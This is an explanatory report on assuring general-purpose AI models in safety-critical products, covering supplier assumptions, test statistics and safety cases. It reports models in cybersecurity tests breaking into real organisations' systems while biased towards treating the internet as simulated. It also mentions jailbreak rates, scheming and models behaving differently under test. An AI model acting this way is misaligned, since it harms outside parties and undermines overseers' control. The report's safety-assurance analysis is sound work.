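# Assuring general-purpose AI models in safety-critical uses their developers do not control

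## Assurance, deployment context and who controls it

Companies train general-purpose AI models for many tasks rather than for one product. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text from patterns in very large bodies of writing. Other companies build these models into their own products, some of which are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or badly damage the environment. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) mentions uses such as conversational assistants in clinics and systems that explain an automated car's decisions while it drives.

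Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as being safe enough to use. Engineers have long provided it for aircraft, reactors and medical devices, using methods that assume someone can examine both the inside of a system and the setting in which it works. With a general-purpose model, this knowledge is split between the developer, which knows the inside of the model, and other organisations, which know the setting.

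### Hazard, risk and the safety case

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a syringe pump, which pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate. A wrong rate is a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm. The hazard is distinct from the harm, which a nurse may prevent by noticing in time, and from its cause, which might be a sticking valve, a failed resistor or a mistyped number. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the same wrong rate carries a small risk with a mild drug and a large one with a strong opioid.

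Safety engineers start from the hazard and work down to the faults that could cause it. They remove the hazard if they can. Otherwise they add controls, such as an alarm, a second sensor of a different design, or software written and checked to a stricter standard. Some risk remains, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how a named "risk owner" must then either accept it or spend more to reduce it.

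A pump can also harm a patient while working as its designers intended, for instance if they allowed a rate that no infant could survive. Engineers call protection against this kind of harm the safety of the intended functionality. It matters a great deal for language models, because a model can write a fluent sentence containing the wrong dose without anything having broken.

The safety case brings all this together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the pump, the argument might be that two independent mechanisms would both have to fail before a patient received an overdose, and the evidence would include test records for each. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), a good safety case includes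 judgements of both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A pump may be extremely safe, for example, but a week of running without error is poor evidence that it is.

### The same robot in two places

McDermid and colleagues consider what would make a humanoid robot safe in two settings. In a care home, it might work in close contact with frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so the controls include limiting the force it can apply and taking great care over the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance. That control would not protect a care-home resident who grabs the robot's arm, so an engineer cannot choose the right controls from the robot's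 properties alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Good coding practice matters, as the quality of the metal does, but it is not enough to show that the aircraft is safe.

The accident record supports the regulators. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that arose because engineers failed to verify a system against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the earlier work of establishing that those requirements cover every hazard. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, where the safety work had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If mature industries go wrong mostly in understanding the setting in which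 a system will be used, a component whose maker does not know that setting is a serious problem.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the assessment of a system in its context of use *downstream* safety. *Upstream* safety is work on the model itself, before anyone has decided how it will be used, and it involves looking for different things.

Developers test what a model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and whether it could evade human control. They also employ "red teams", experts who try to make it misbehave. They mostly address the problems they find by training the model further and filtering its inputs and outputs. Engineers who build the model into a particular system study what could go wrong in that setting, what would cause it and how separate failures might combine. They rely mainly on the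 architecture of the whole system, in which a second, different component catches the errors of the first.

Upstream and downstream figures are hard to compare. A downstream target might be at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, while in upstream tests "jailbreaks", inputs that get past a model's safeguards, have succeeded tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that such models are too dangerous, since that depends on the use. If a ship's crew has no wish to jailbreak its voyage planner, a high jailbreak rate may matter little, but how often the planner misreads a water depth matters a great deal, and jailbreak tests do not measure that.

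Some developers and researchers have begun to write safety cases for models, but these address other harms. Feakins and colleagues criticise this literature for concentrating on catastrophe and on the moment of release, whereas an engineering safety case runs from early design to decommissioning. One influential definition of catastrophic harm that they cite starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, which excludes a wrong dose from a syringe pump that kills one person.

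Bloomfield and Rushby locate the difficulty within the ordinary engineering process, which they divide into eight steps. Engineers

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system must do there;
3. analyse the hazards;
4. set safety requirements;
5. check that those requirements deal with the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it and verify it;
8. assemble the overall case.

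The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly carry out steps 1 to 5 because it does not know the environment, so whoever builds the application must do them. Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for everyone because nobody yet understands in detail how a trained model produces a particular output.

### Developer, integrator and operator

The *developer* trains the model and supplies it to others. The *integrator* builds it into a product, such as a program that drafts drug orders for infusion pumps. The *operator*, in this example a hospital, uses the finished product. One organisation may fill two of these roles, and a separate company may host the model on its own computers. The table shows what each party typically knows and controls. *Weights* are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a model responds.

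| | Knows | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and methods; its own test results; planned updates | Weights; built-in safeguards; the version on offer, if it runs the service | The finished product; the equipment around it; the people at risk |
| Integrator | The product's purpose and design; its own instructions to the model; its own test results | Instructions, filters and backup components; the choice of model | Training data; with a hosted model, also the weights and the details of updates; daily practice at each site |
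| Operator | Users and patients; surrounding equipment; workload; local procedures | Procedures and staff training; whether to act on an output, or use the product at all | Training data and weights; the integrator's instructions to the model; often, which version produced an answer |

Risk depends on how severe an error would be and how probable it is, and the table shows that different parties hold the knowledge needed to judge each. The operator and integrator are best placed to judge severity. Judging probability requires knowing the model well, and Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, observes that those who deploy general-purpose AI often lack the necessary access to the model and its data, even when they have a specific use in view. The developer has that access but does not have the inputs the model will receive on the ward. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model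 providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular configuration and operating environment. European law gives each party duties, but *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) finds that the integrator's information gaps largely persist.

Harm can also arise from how components interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, the company's server passes on a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. As a result, a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Each supplier could plausibly have tested its own component and found nothing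 wrong. Neumann and Singh argue that typically no single party can observe all the components and how they interact.

### A hosted service or a copy of the weights

This division depends on how the integrator obtains the model. With service access, the integrator's product sends inputs to computers that the developer or a host runs, and receives outputs. With open weights, the integrator downloads the model and runs it on machines it chooses.

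*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing. An integrator who tests a closed model therefore tests the whole procedure as it was at the time, and the provider can change it afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Any product that followed the current version of GPT-4o would have changed twice without its maker doing anything. The provider's ability to make changes is sometimes a benefit, as it was when OpenAI withdrew this update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's release of the weights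 of gpt-oss-120b, which no one can withdraw.

Open weights prevent developers from silently updating a model and changing how a system behaves. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found that this was one attraction of open models for the hobbyists and builders it studied. It also matters a good deal for assurance, because test results still apply when the model in use is the one that was tested.

The integrator still inherits the effects of the model's original training, usually without being able to examine it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the process that used it. Suppose the model confuses two drugs with similar names. The integrator can fine-tune it, or train it further, on corrected examples, but cannot search the original data for the source of the confusion. *Project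 Greenhouse* (2026) points out that the integrator also cannot rebuild the model on a different mixture of data unless the developer has released the materials. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safeguards, so the developer's test results may no longer hold for the altered copy. If the developer publishes a correction, it reaches only the integrators who choose to install it.

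Open weights give the integrator of a safety-critical product a fixed model to test, but also leave it with more of the assurance work. If the integrator accesses the model as a service, the developer stays involved but learns little about the ward or factory where the model is used. Tse and colleagues judge that even providers who can monitor usage have a limited view of what their customers do with a model.

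### Safety, security and the shared model

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Habli adds intent to the distinction, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. A security breach can also make a system unsafe, which is the idea behind a slogan of Britain's National Protective Security Authority, "if it's not secure it's not safe". For example, if an intruder breaches a syringe pump's security and alters its rate, the patient can receive the same overdose that a sticking valve might have caused.

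A shared model, one that many separate systems depend on, links safety and security more closely. Engineers rely on separate parts failing independently. If two independent checkers each miss one error in a thousand, both will miss the same error about once in a million. If both run on one model and overlook the same errors, they will together still miss about one in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once for the same reason. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two "different" models may have similar limitations if they learned from the same data. Such a weakness threatens safety when it produces errors by chance, and security when an attacker finds it, because an input that defeats the model in one product may work in others.

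It is hard to establish how many products share a model. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to identify business ties between AI companies. They found that the best-connected tenth of 1,204 companies held about 85% of the ties concerning models. Their search began from 36 large model providers, which skews coverage towards those providers, and they counted ties rather than sales or installed systems. Their findings make heavy sharing of models likely, but don't show how much of it reaches hospitals or industrial plants.

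A developer's safety claims do not transfer to customers as easily as its models do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional company that makes robots that share workspaces with people and wants to write its product code with an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse the developer's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its users did not intend). The argument covered deployment inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight. Its threshold for severe harm, as Barrett and colleagues read it, was above a billion dollars, while the robot company's limit was ten million. "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", they write, and they report that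 leading developers do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build on. Anyone assessing a product that contains such a model therefore has to ask who makes each safety claim and on what evidence.

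## Components built before their use is known: the car industry's rule

Carmakers buy many parts from suppliers who do not know which car will use them or for what purpose. A chip company may sell the same microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, for use in brakes, windows and steering locks. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers can treat such a part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the company integrating the part checks them against the actual car. The developer of a general-purpose model is in much the same position as the chip company, so the rule is worth trying on a language model.

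### How the rule works

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, Germany's electrical and electronics industry association, gives carmakers' suppliers the example of software that controls a steering lock. The lock must never engage while the car is moving. The software gets the car's speed from another computer in the vehicle, and if it receives a speed of zero while the car is driving on a motorway, it could lock the wheel. *Renesas Functional Safety Support for Automotive (3)* (Guo, 2021) divides the procedure for such software into three steps.

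1. The supplier states its assumptions. Here it might assume that the car will need the lock to stay open whenever the wheels are turning, and that the speed will arrive in messages protected against corruption.
2. The supplier develops the software to meet the assumed requirements and gathers evidence that it does. ISO 26262 grades the rigour of this work from A to D, and the steering lock needs D, the strictest. The supplier also writes a safety manual, which lists the assumptions and explains how to install the software safely.
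3. The integrator works out what the actual car requires, compares this with what the supplier assumed, and checks that every assumption holds.

If the car's speed messages have no protection against corruption, the integrator must either add a safety measure, such as a second source for the speed, or choose different software. Guo adds that the supplier may change the software, or the integrator may change the whole system's requirements. The integrator must also deal with any hazard that the software does not cover, and justify any departure from the manual. The chip company Microchip tells integrators in a manual that they are "required to fulfill all Assumptions of Use".

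The supplier's claim is therefore conditional. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) expresses it as a contract, in which a component guarantees some behaviour only if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. The paper also notes that ISO 26262 lists the information an integrator needs but offers no guidance on capturing or validating the assumptions. Guo concedes that checking them all can take a long time and may require a good knowledge of the software. This will be harder with a language model than with a steering lock, whose supplier can explain every line of the program.

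### Medical devices and software of unknown provenance

The medical standard IEC 62304, first published in 2006, covers components from less helpful suppliers. Its category of *software of unknown provenance* includes, according to LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304*, existing components whose makers kept no adequate records of how they developed them. The device maker must name each such component in its development plan, along with its version and a way of managing changes. MedDeviceGuide, an online guide to the standard, explains that the maker must also write down what the component has to do in that particular device, because a general description is not enough. In Siemens's (2023) summary, the maker may use any software in a medical device if it mitigates the risk.

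Under the car industry's rule, the integrator checks assumptions that the supplier has written, whereas under the medical standard the integrator writes the requirements itself and needs nothing from the supplier. The medical approach suits the present market for language models better, but it leaves the integrator to find all the evidence. A pump maker can easily require that a model never confuse morphine with hydromorphone, a much stronger opioid, but showing that it never does is much harder.

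*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI with simpler, better-understood components, and notes that this closely resembles the older methods for software of unknown provenance.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked.

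The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to disturb software that worked.

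The alignment program converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format with a fixed maximum. Engineers had found seven variables that might exceed the limit in such conversions, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin made them safe. This was true of the velocity figure on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

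About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number passed the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The designers had included the backup to handle random hardware faults, so it could not protect against a common-cause failure, in which both units fail because of the same error.

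Either the supplier or the integrator could have prevented this failure by following the car industry's procedure. The supplier would have declared the unit's velocity limit, and the integrator would have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory. But the unit's specification omitted this limit, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements. As a result, nobody tested the unit on the new trajectory, although simulations after the accident reproduced the failure. The Inquiry Board thought that declaring limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

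A supplier can declare only the limits it knows about, and the Ariane engineers had examined the velocity variable and wrongly concluded that it was safe. Their limit was at least a definite number that anyone could have found in the program, but a language model's developer has no comparable place to look for the model's limits.

The Inquiry Board also recommended that no software function should run in flight unless the flight needs it. Reused car components, too, often include functions that a particular car does not need. ZVEI describes how an integrator can remove the unwanted code, or monitor the program to make sure nothing calls it. An integrator who wants a language model only to fill in pump orders has no reliable way to delete its ability to write fiction, because no separate block of code holds that ability. The integrator can only restrict what goes into the model and what happens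 to the output.

### Models told that they were in a simulation

A false assumption about surroundings also contributed to three incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company tests how well its models can break into computers by setting them exercises on closed networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises.

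Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models to measure what the models could do without them. This was safe only if the network was isolated, so that isolation was what the car industry calls an assumption of use. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to this operational mistake. In September 2026, after finding a fourth incident, it revised that account. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

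This complicates the third step of the rule. With a steering lock, an integrator who finds a false assumption can correct it and expect the software to behave as its manual describes. But a language model's input may include the description of its surroundings, and the integrator then also has to test whether correcting that description changes what the model does.

### Five assumptions for a pump order

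Developers of general-purpose models do not usually give integrators a list of assumptions to check. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies on whether they state the assumptions behind their measures against losing control of a model. Ten scored 10% or less. Those measures do not concern products such as pumps, but companies that leave out the assumptions behind their own safeguards are unlikely to have listed assumptions for a hospital.

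An integrator could draft the list itself. Suppose a doctor types a request and a language model turns it into a draft order for a syringe pump, giving the drug, its concentration and the rate. A conventional program compares the rate with the hospital's limit for that drug, and a pharmacist approves the order. The table lists five assumptions that this product's safety might depend on.

| Assumption | How the integrator could check it | Result |
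|---|---|---|
| Doctors write in English, about adult patients, and request one of 40 listed drugs | Design the order form to refuse anything else | Can be checked and enforced |
| The conventional program blocks every rate above the limit, and the pharmacist notices other errors | Test the program on either side of each limit; in a trial, add known errors to the pharmacist's queue and count those missed | Program: yes. Pharmacist: partly, since attention varies with workload |
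| The model in use is the version that the integrator tested | With open weights, compare the files; with a hosted service, repeat a fixed set of tests and rely on the provider's word | Yes with open weights; otherwise partly |
| The test requests resemble those that doctors will write | Compare them with the hospital's records, and keep comparing after launch | Partly, and only with the hospital's help |
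| The model makes no kind of error that both the program and the pharmacist would miss | Look for such errors in tests and in use | No, because nobody has a complete list of the kinds of error |

The integrator handles assumptions about equipment it designs itself best, and has the most trouble listing the model's possible errors. Engineers analysing ordinary control software work through prompts such as "too late", "too high" and "not at all", and ZVEI relies on experts to judge whether the resulting list is complete. A language model might name the wrong drug and give a normal rate for that drug. The conventional program would pass that order, and a busy pharmacist might too. The integrator can add this error to its list once someone has thought of it, but has little basis for deciding that the list is complete.

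The second step of the rule is also hard to apply. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) observe in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that a carmaker could once require the supplier of a machine-learning component to follow good practice from data collection through testing, but has little such control over a general-purpose model.

### Too many possible uses

McDermid and colleagues doubt that the rule works well even for hardware. One of them advised on a flat electric motor intended for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels, with either one motor or two. The arrangement matters because a motor that suddenly cuts out may pull the car sideways if it drives one wheel, but is more likely just to slow the car down if it drives a whole axle. An engineer who analyses the motor out of context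 has to cover every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design. An engineer who analysed a language model this way would have to cover far more than four possible uses.

The objection is a good one, but suppliers of ordinary components answer it by stating a limited range of uses and making no promise about the rest. Guo describes how suppliers of configurable software either test a permitted range of settings in advance or test each customer's settings after release. A model developer could do something similar for a paying customer by running the pump maker's own instructions and sample requests through the model before each update. But this would assure only one use of the model, and the developer would have to start again for the next customer. McDermid and colleagues compare out-of-context analysis with the general tests that developers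 already run on their models. Those tests are cheaper because developers run them once for everybody, but for the same reason their results do not carry over to a particular hospital.

### The mix of inputs

Imagine that a model fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones. If the developer's test contains 99 routine requests for every unusual one, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%.

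In a specialist ward where half the requests are unusual, it is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

The model has not changed, and the developer reported its result honestly, but the failure rate on the ward is about 17 times the rate in the developer's test. Even in that test, the 1% of requests that were unusual caused a third of the failures. An integrator cannot see this from the 0.149% average, or use that average to calculate the failure rate for its own ward.

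Developers could help by publishing a separate rate for each kind of input. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems. Each component has a separate safety contract for each situation, and the method combines the contracts according to how likely each situation is. With separate rates, the pump maker could put its own proportions into the sum above, but it would still have to assume that the hospital's unusual requests are as difficult as the developer's. The 5% figure may be badly wrong if the developer's unusual requests were mostly misspellings and the ward's involve rare combinations of drugs.

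### How many tests would be enough

The integrator could instead test the finished product on requests from the ward. If *n* independent, representative tests produce no failures, the integrator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This result, called the *rule of three*, follows from the chance of passing all *n* tests, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. For a small *p*, this chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

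To show that the model fails less than once in 100,000 requests, the integrator therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure. A hospital that writes 100 pump orders a day would take more than eight years to produce that many. Someone also has to check each answer, which would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours at one minute per answer. If one test fails, the number required rises to about 474,000.

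Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must draw tests at random from the conditions of actual use, run them in a setting that reproduces those conditions, and have grounds for expecting the future to resemble the past. Rewording 1,000 requests in 300 ways does not produce 300,000 independent tests. Testers may have to start again after the model is updated.

Aircraft makers face a much stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets it by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aircraft makers avoid this by examining the design. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *n* without one is only about even. If their analysis has already made them 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same test supports a prediction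 of roughly 10*n* further hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand current machine-learning systems well enough for this, so the maker of the pump product cannot claim the tenfold benefit for its language model.

Checking the model's orders with a conventional program can reduce the reliability that has to be shown for the model. If the program stops 99 of every 100 wrong orders, the model can make one error in 1,000 requests and the product will still let through only one in 100,000. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the model's rate of one in 1,000. By the same rule of three, the integrator would need to see the program stop about 300 of the model's wrong orders in a row, and those orders would have to be typical of the model's errors on the ward. If many of those errors name the wrong drug at a normal rate, the program will let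 them through.

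## A safety case for a system built on someone else's model: the BIG Argument

A hospital considering a pump-order product needs the maker's test results and list of assumptions, along with an explanation of why these show that the product is safe enough for its patients. A safety case provides that explanation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets out how to write one for a system that contains AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects the technical evidence with the people and organisations around the system. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, which starts from hazards in a known setting.

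### Claims, context and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. "The product is safe" is too vague to check. "The product is acceptably safe for drafting syringe-pump orders for adults on one ward" is better because it names a use and a place. The claim holds only within its *context*, which here is the ward, the permitted drugs and the version of the model. In Britain, "acceptably" usually means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues explain that the risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

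The writer then divides the top claim into *sub-claims*, often one for each hazard, and explains why they would together establish it. The writer keeps dividing until a piece of *evidence*, such as a set of test records, can support each sub-claim directly. The reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims matters as much as the evidence. Test records, for example, need an argument that the test requests resembled those from the ward. Habli and colleagues draw these links in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language common in safety engineering. They also mark each step that a reader might doubt and attach a separate argument for it, such as an argument that the list of hazards is complete.

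Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own, most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

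### The four parts of the BIG Argument

The top-level argument is ethical and follows a York method called PRAISE (Principles-based Ethics Assurance). Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone the system affects. A pump product would fail this test if it saved doctors time while patients took on extra risk and gained nothing. The ethical argument also matters directly for safety, because a pharmacist's approval is a weak safeguard if the pharmacist does not feel free to overrule the product.

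The argument beneath it covers the whole system and uses SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Its main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life, both within its intended context and when something takes it outside that context. Engineers support this claim by identifying hazards and deriving safety requirements from them, which requires knowing how people really work. Habli and colleagues describe a study of drug infusions in intensive care. Under the official procedure, nurses must have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription later. A product that required an electronic order could therefore delay the drug, and testing the language model would not reveal that hazard.

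The system argument assigns some of its requirements to the AI model. For a model trained for one purpose, York uses AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), whose main claim is that the model meets those requirements in the defined environment. AMLAS has six stages: defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

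York researchers applied the method to a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm the patient. The model recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, while clinicians treating the same patients made such a change in 3%. The researchers traced this hazard to the model's training, then retrained it with information about relative dose changes and a penalty for large ones. The rate fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the result does not establish that the model is safe.

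General-purpose models have a separate argument, which Habli and colleagues adapted from a 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and others. Its main claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot produce such an outcome or that a control reduces the risk. The evidence comes from the developer's tests, red teams and outside audits. Habli and colleagues caution that research on these arguments is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny. They think developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not, for example, hide its behaviour during tests, and that the risk to people should then be assessed as soon as the model's use is defined.

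An integrator building on a general-purpose model needs both model arguments, and BIG includes an optional link between them. If the pump product adds passages from the hospital's drug guide to each request it sends the model, the integrator can justify that design in the purpose-specific argument. But AMLAS also calls for an account of the training data and the training itself. The integrator of a closed model can define the model's role, set requirements, and test and deploy the finished product, but it could not have made the correction that the York researchers made to the sepsis model.

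### A safety argument for pump orders

Suppose the pump-order product, with its rate-checking program and its pharmacist, uses a hosted, closed model. The top claim is that the product is acceptably safe for drafting orders for adults on one ward, from the list of 40 drugs. The table sketches the argument supporting that claim and marks what the integrator cannot supply alone.

| Part of BIG | Sub-claim | Evidence | Needs the developer? |
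|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The patients who bear the risk also benefit | Delays and errors before and during a trial | No |
| System | Nurses can still give an urgent drug before an order exists | Observation of the ward; emergency drills | No |
| System | The product refuses requests outside its context, and staff can write orders without it | Tests of the form; drills with the product switched off | No |
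| System | The program and the pharmacist stop enough wrong orders | Tests around each limit; a trial with planted errors | No |
| Purpose-specific model | The model drafts the right order often enough | Tests on requests from the ward | No |
| Purpose-specific model | The model learned from sound data about these drugs | Records of the training data and its selection | **Yes** |
| Purpose-specific model | The developer's training choices reduced wrong answers about drugs | Records of training methods and their effects | **Yes** |
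| General-purpose model | The model does not behave differently when it detects a test | Developer's evaluations; study of the model's internal workings | **Mostly** |
| System | The model in use remains the one tested | Provider's record of changes | **Yes** |

With the hospital's help, the integrator can support five of the nine sub-claims. The other four would mostly give it reasons to expect good test results to continue. Without them, its claim about the model rests almost entirely on testing, with its limits and costs.

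It can respond by relying less on the model. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone that uses AI to stabilise its flight and a simple monitor to stop sudden large commands from reaching the propellers. The program that checks pump rates does the same job. Monitors work less well when they have no correct answer to compare with, which Habli and colleagues note is typical for image classifiers. The pump program has this problem with wrong drug names. The doctor knows the right name, so the product could display the drug's name in large type and make the doctor confirm it, which requires nothing from the developer.

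*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be "fully credible" only if someone had also audited the model. This is true for the four marked rows, but an auditor could still learn a great deal from the other five. A product that failed any of those five would be unfit for the ward, no matter how good its model was.

### Closed models and developers' own safety cases

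In *What's Your Context*, Feakins and colleagues extend the BIG Argument to integrators of closed models, adding considerations about both the model and its setting. In their paper on cars, *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, they put more weight on measures around the model, such as choosing it carefully and monitoring it in use, because retraining a model on human feedback is expensive and generally a job for the developer.

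Integrators can also tell a model in plain language how to behave. Feakins and colleagues report early success with such instructions elsewhere, but they regard them as unproven in safety-critical work until someone tests them in context. They repeat other researchers' comparison with a fox guarding a henhouse, because the model that needs controlling is also the one that has to follow the instructions. They leave open what developers owe the safety engineers who depend on their models.

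A safety case from the developer could fill some of the marked rows. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) were early to propose that developers of the most capable models should write safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues object that this work mostly tries to justify a finished model by showing that tests found nothing dangerous. They write that engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

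Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the reasoning. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal would create a separate safety case for a model's initial training, which they think would hide how decisions at different stages affect one another.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects on a more basic level that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They sketch a safety case for two hazards: a model that deceives people about its aims and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards.

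An integrator would get more from this sketch than from a case written only for release, because it would include some record of how the developer trained the model, though still nothing about morphine. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for the model as a component, which they could use in their own arguments. Such a case would be usable on the ward only if it named the exact version of the model it covers.

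### Updates, withdrawal and version pinning

A safety case for a bridge can stay valid for years if nobody alters the bridge. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that an application's owner cannot count on the model staying unchanged when another company maintains it.

An update to the model affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Tests of the pump product's rate-checking program remain valid because the program has not changed, but tests of the old model no longer apply to the model in use. The trial with the pharmacist is still partly valid, since the new model may make errors that are easier or harder to notice.

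A provider can also cut off access. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) describes a firm that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 downstream accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. On a ward, a sudden loss of access could be a hazard if staff were out of practice at writing orders by hand, so the argument above includes drills with the product switched off.

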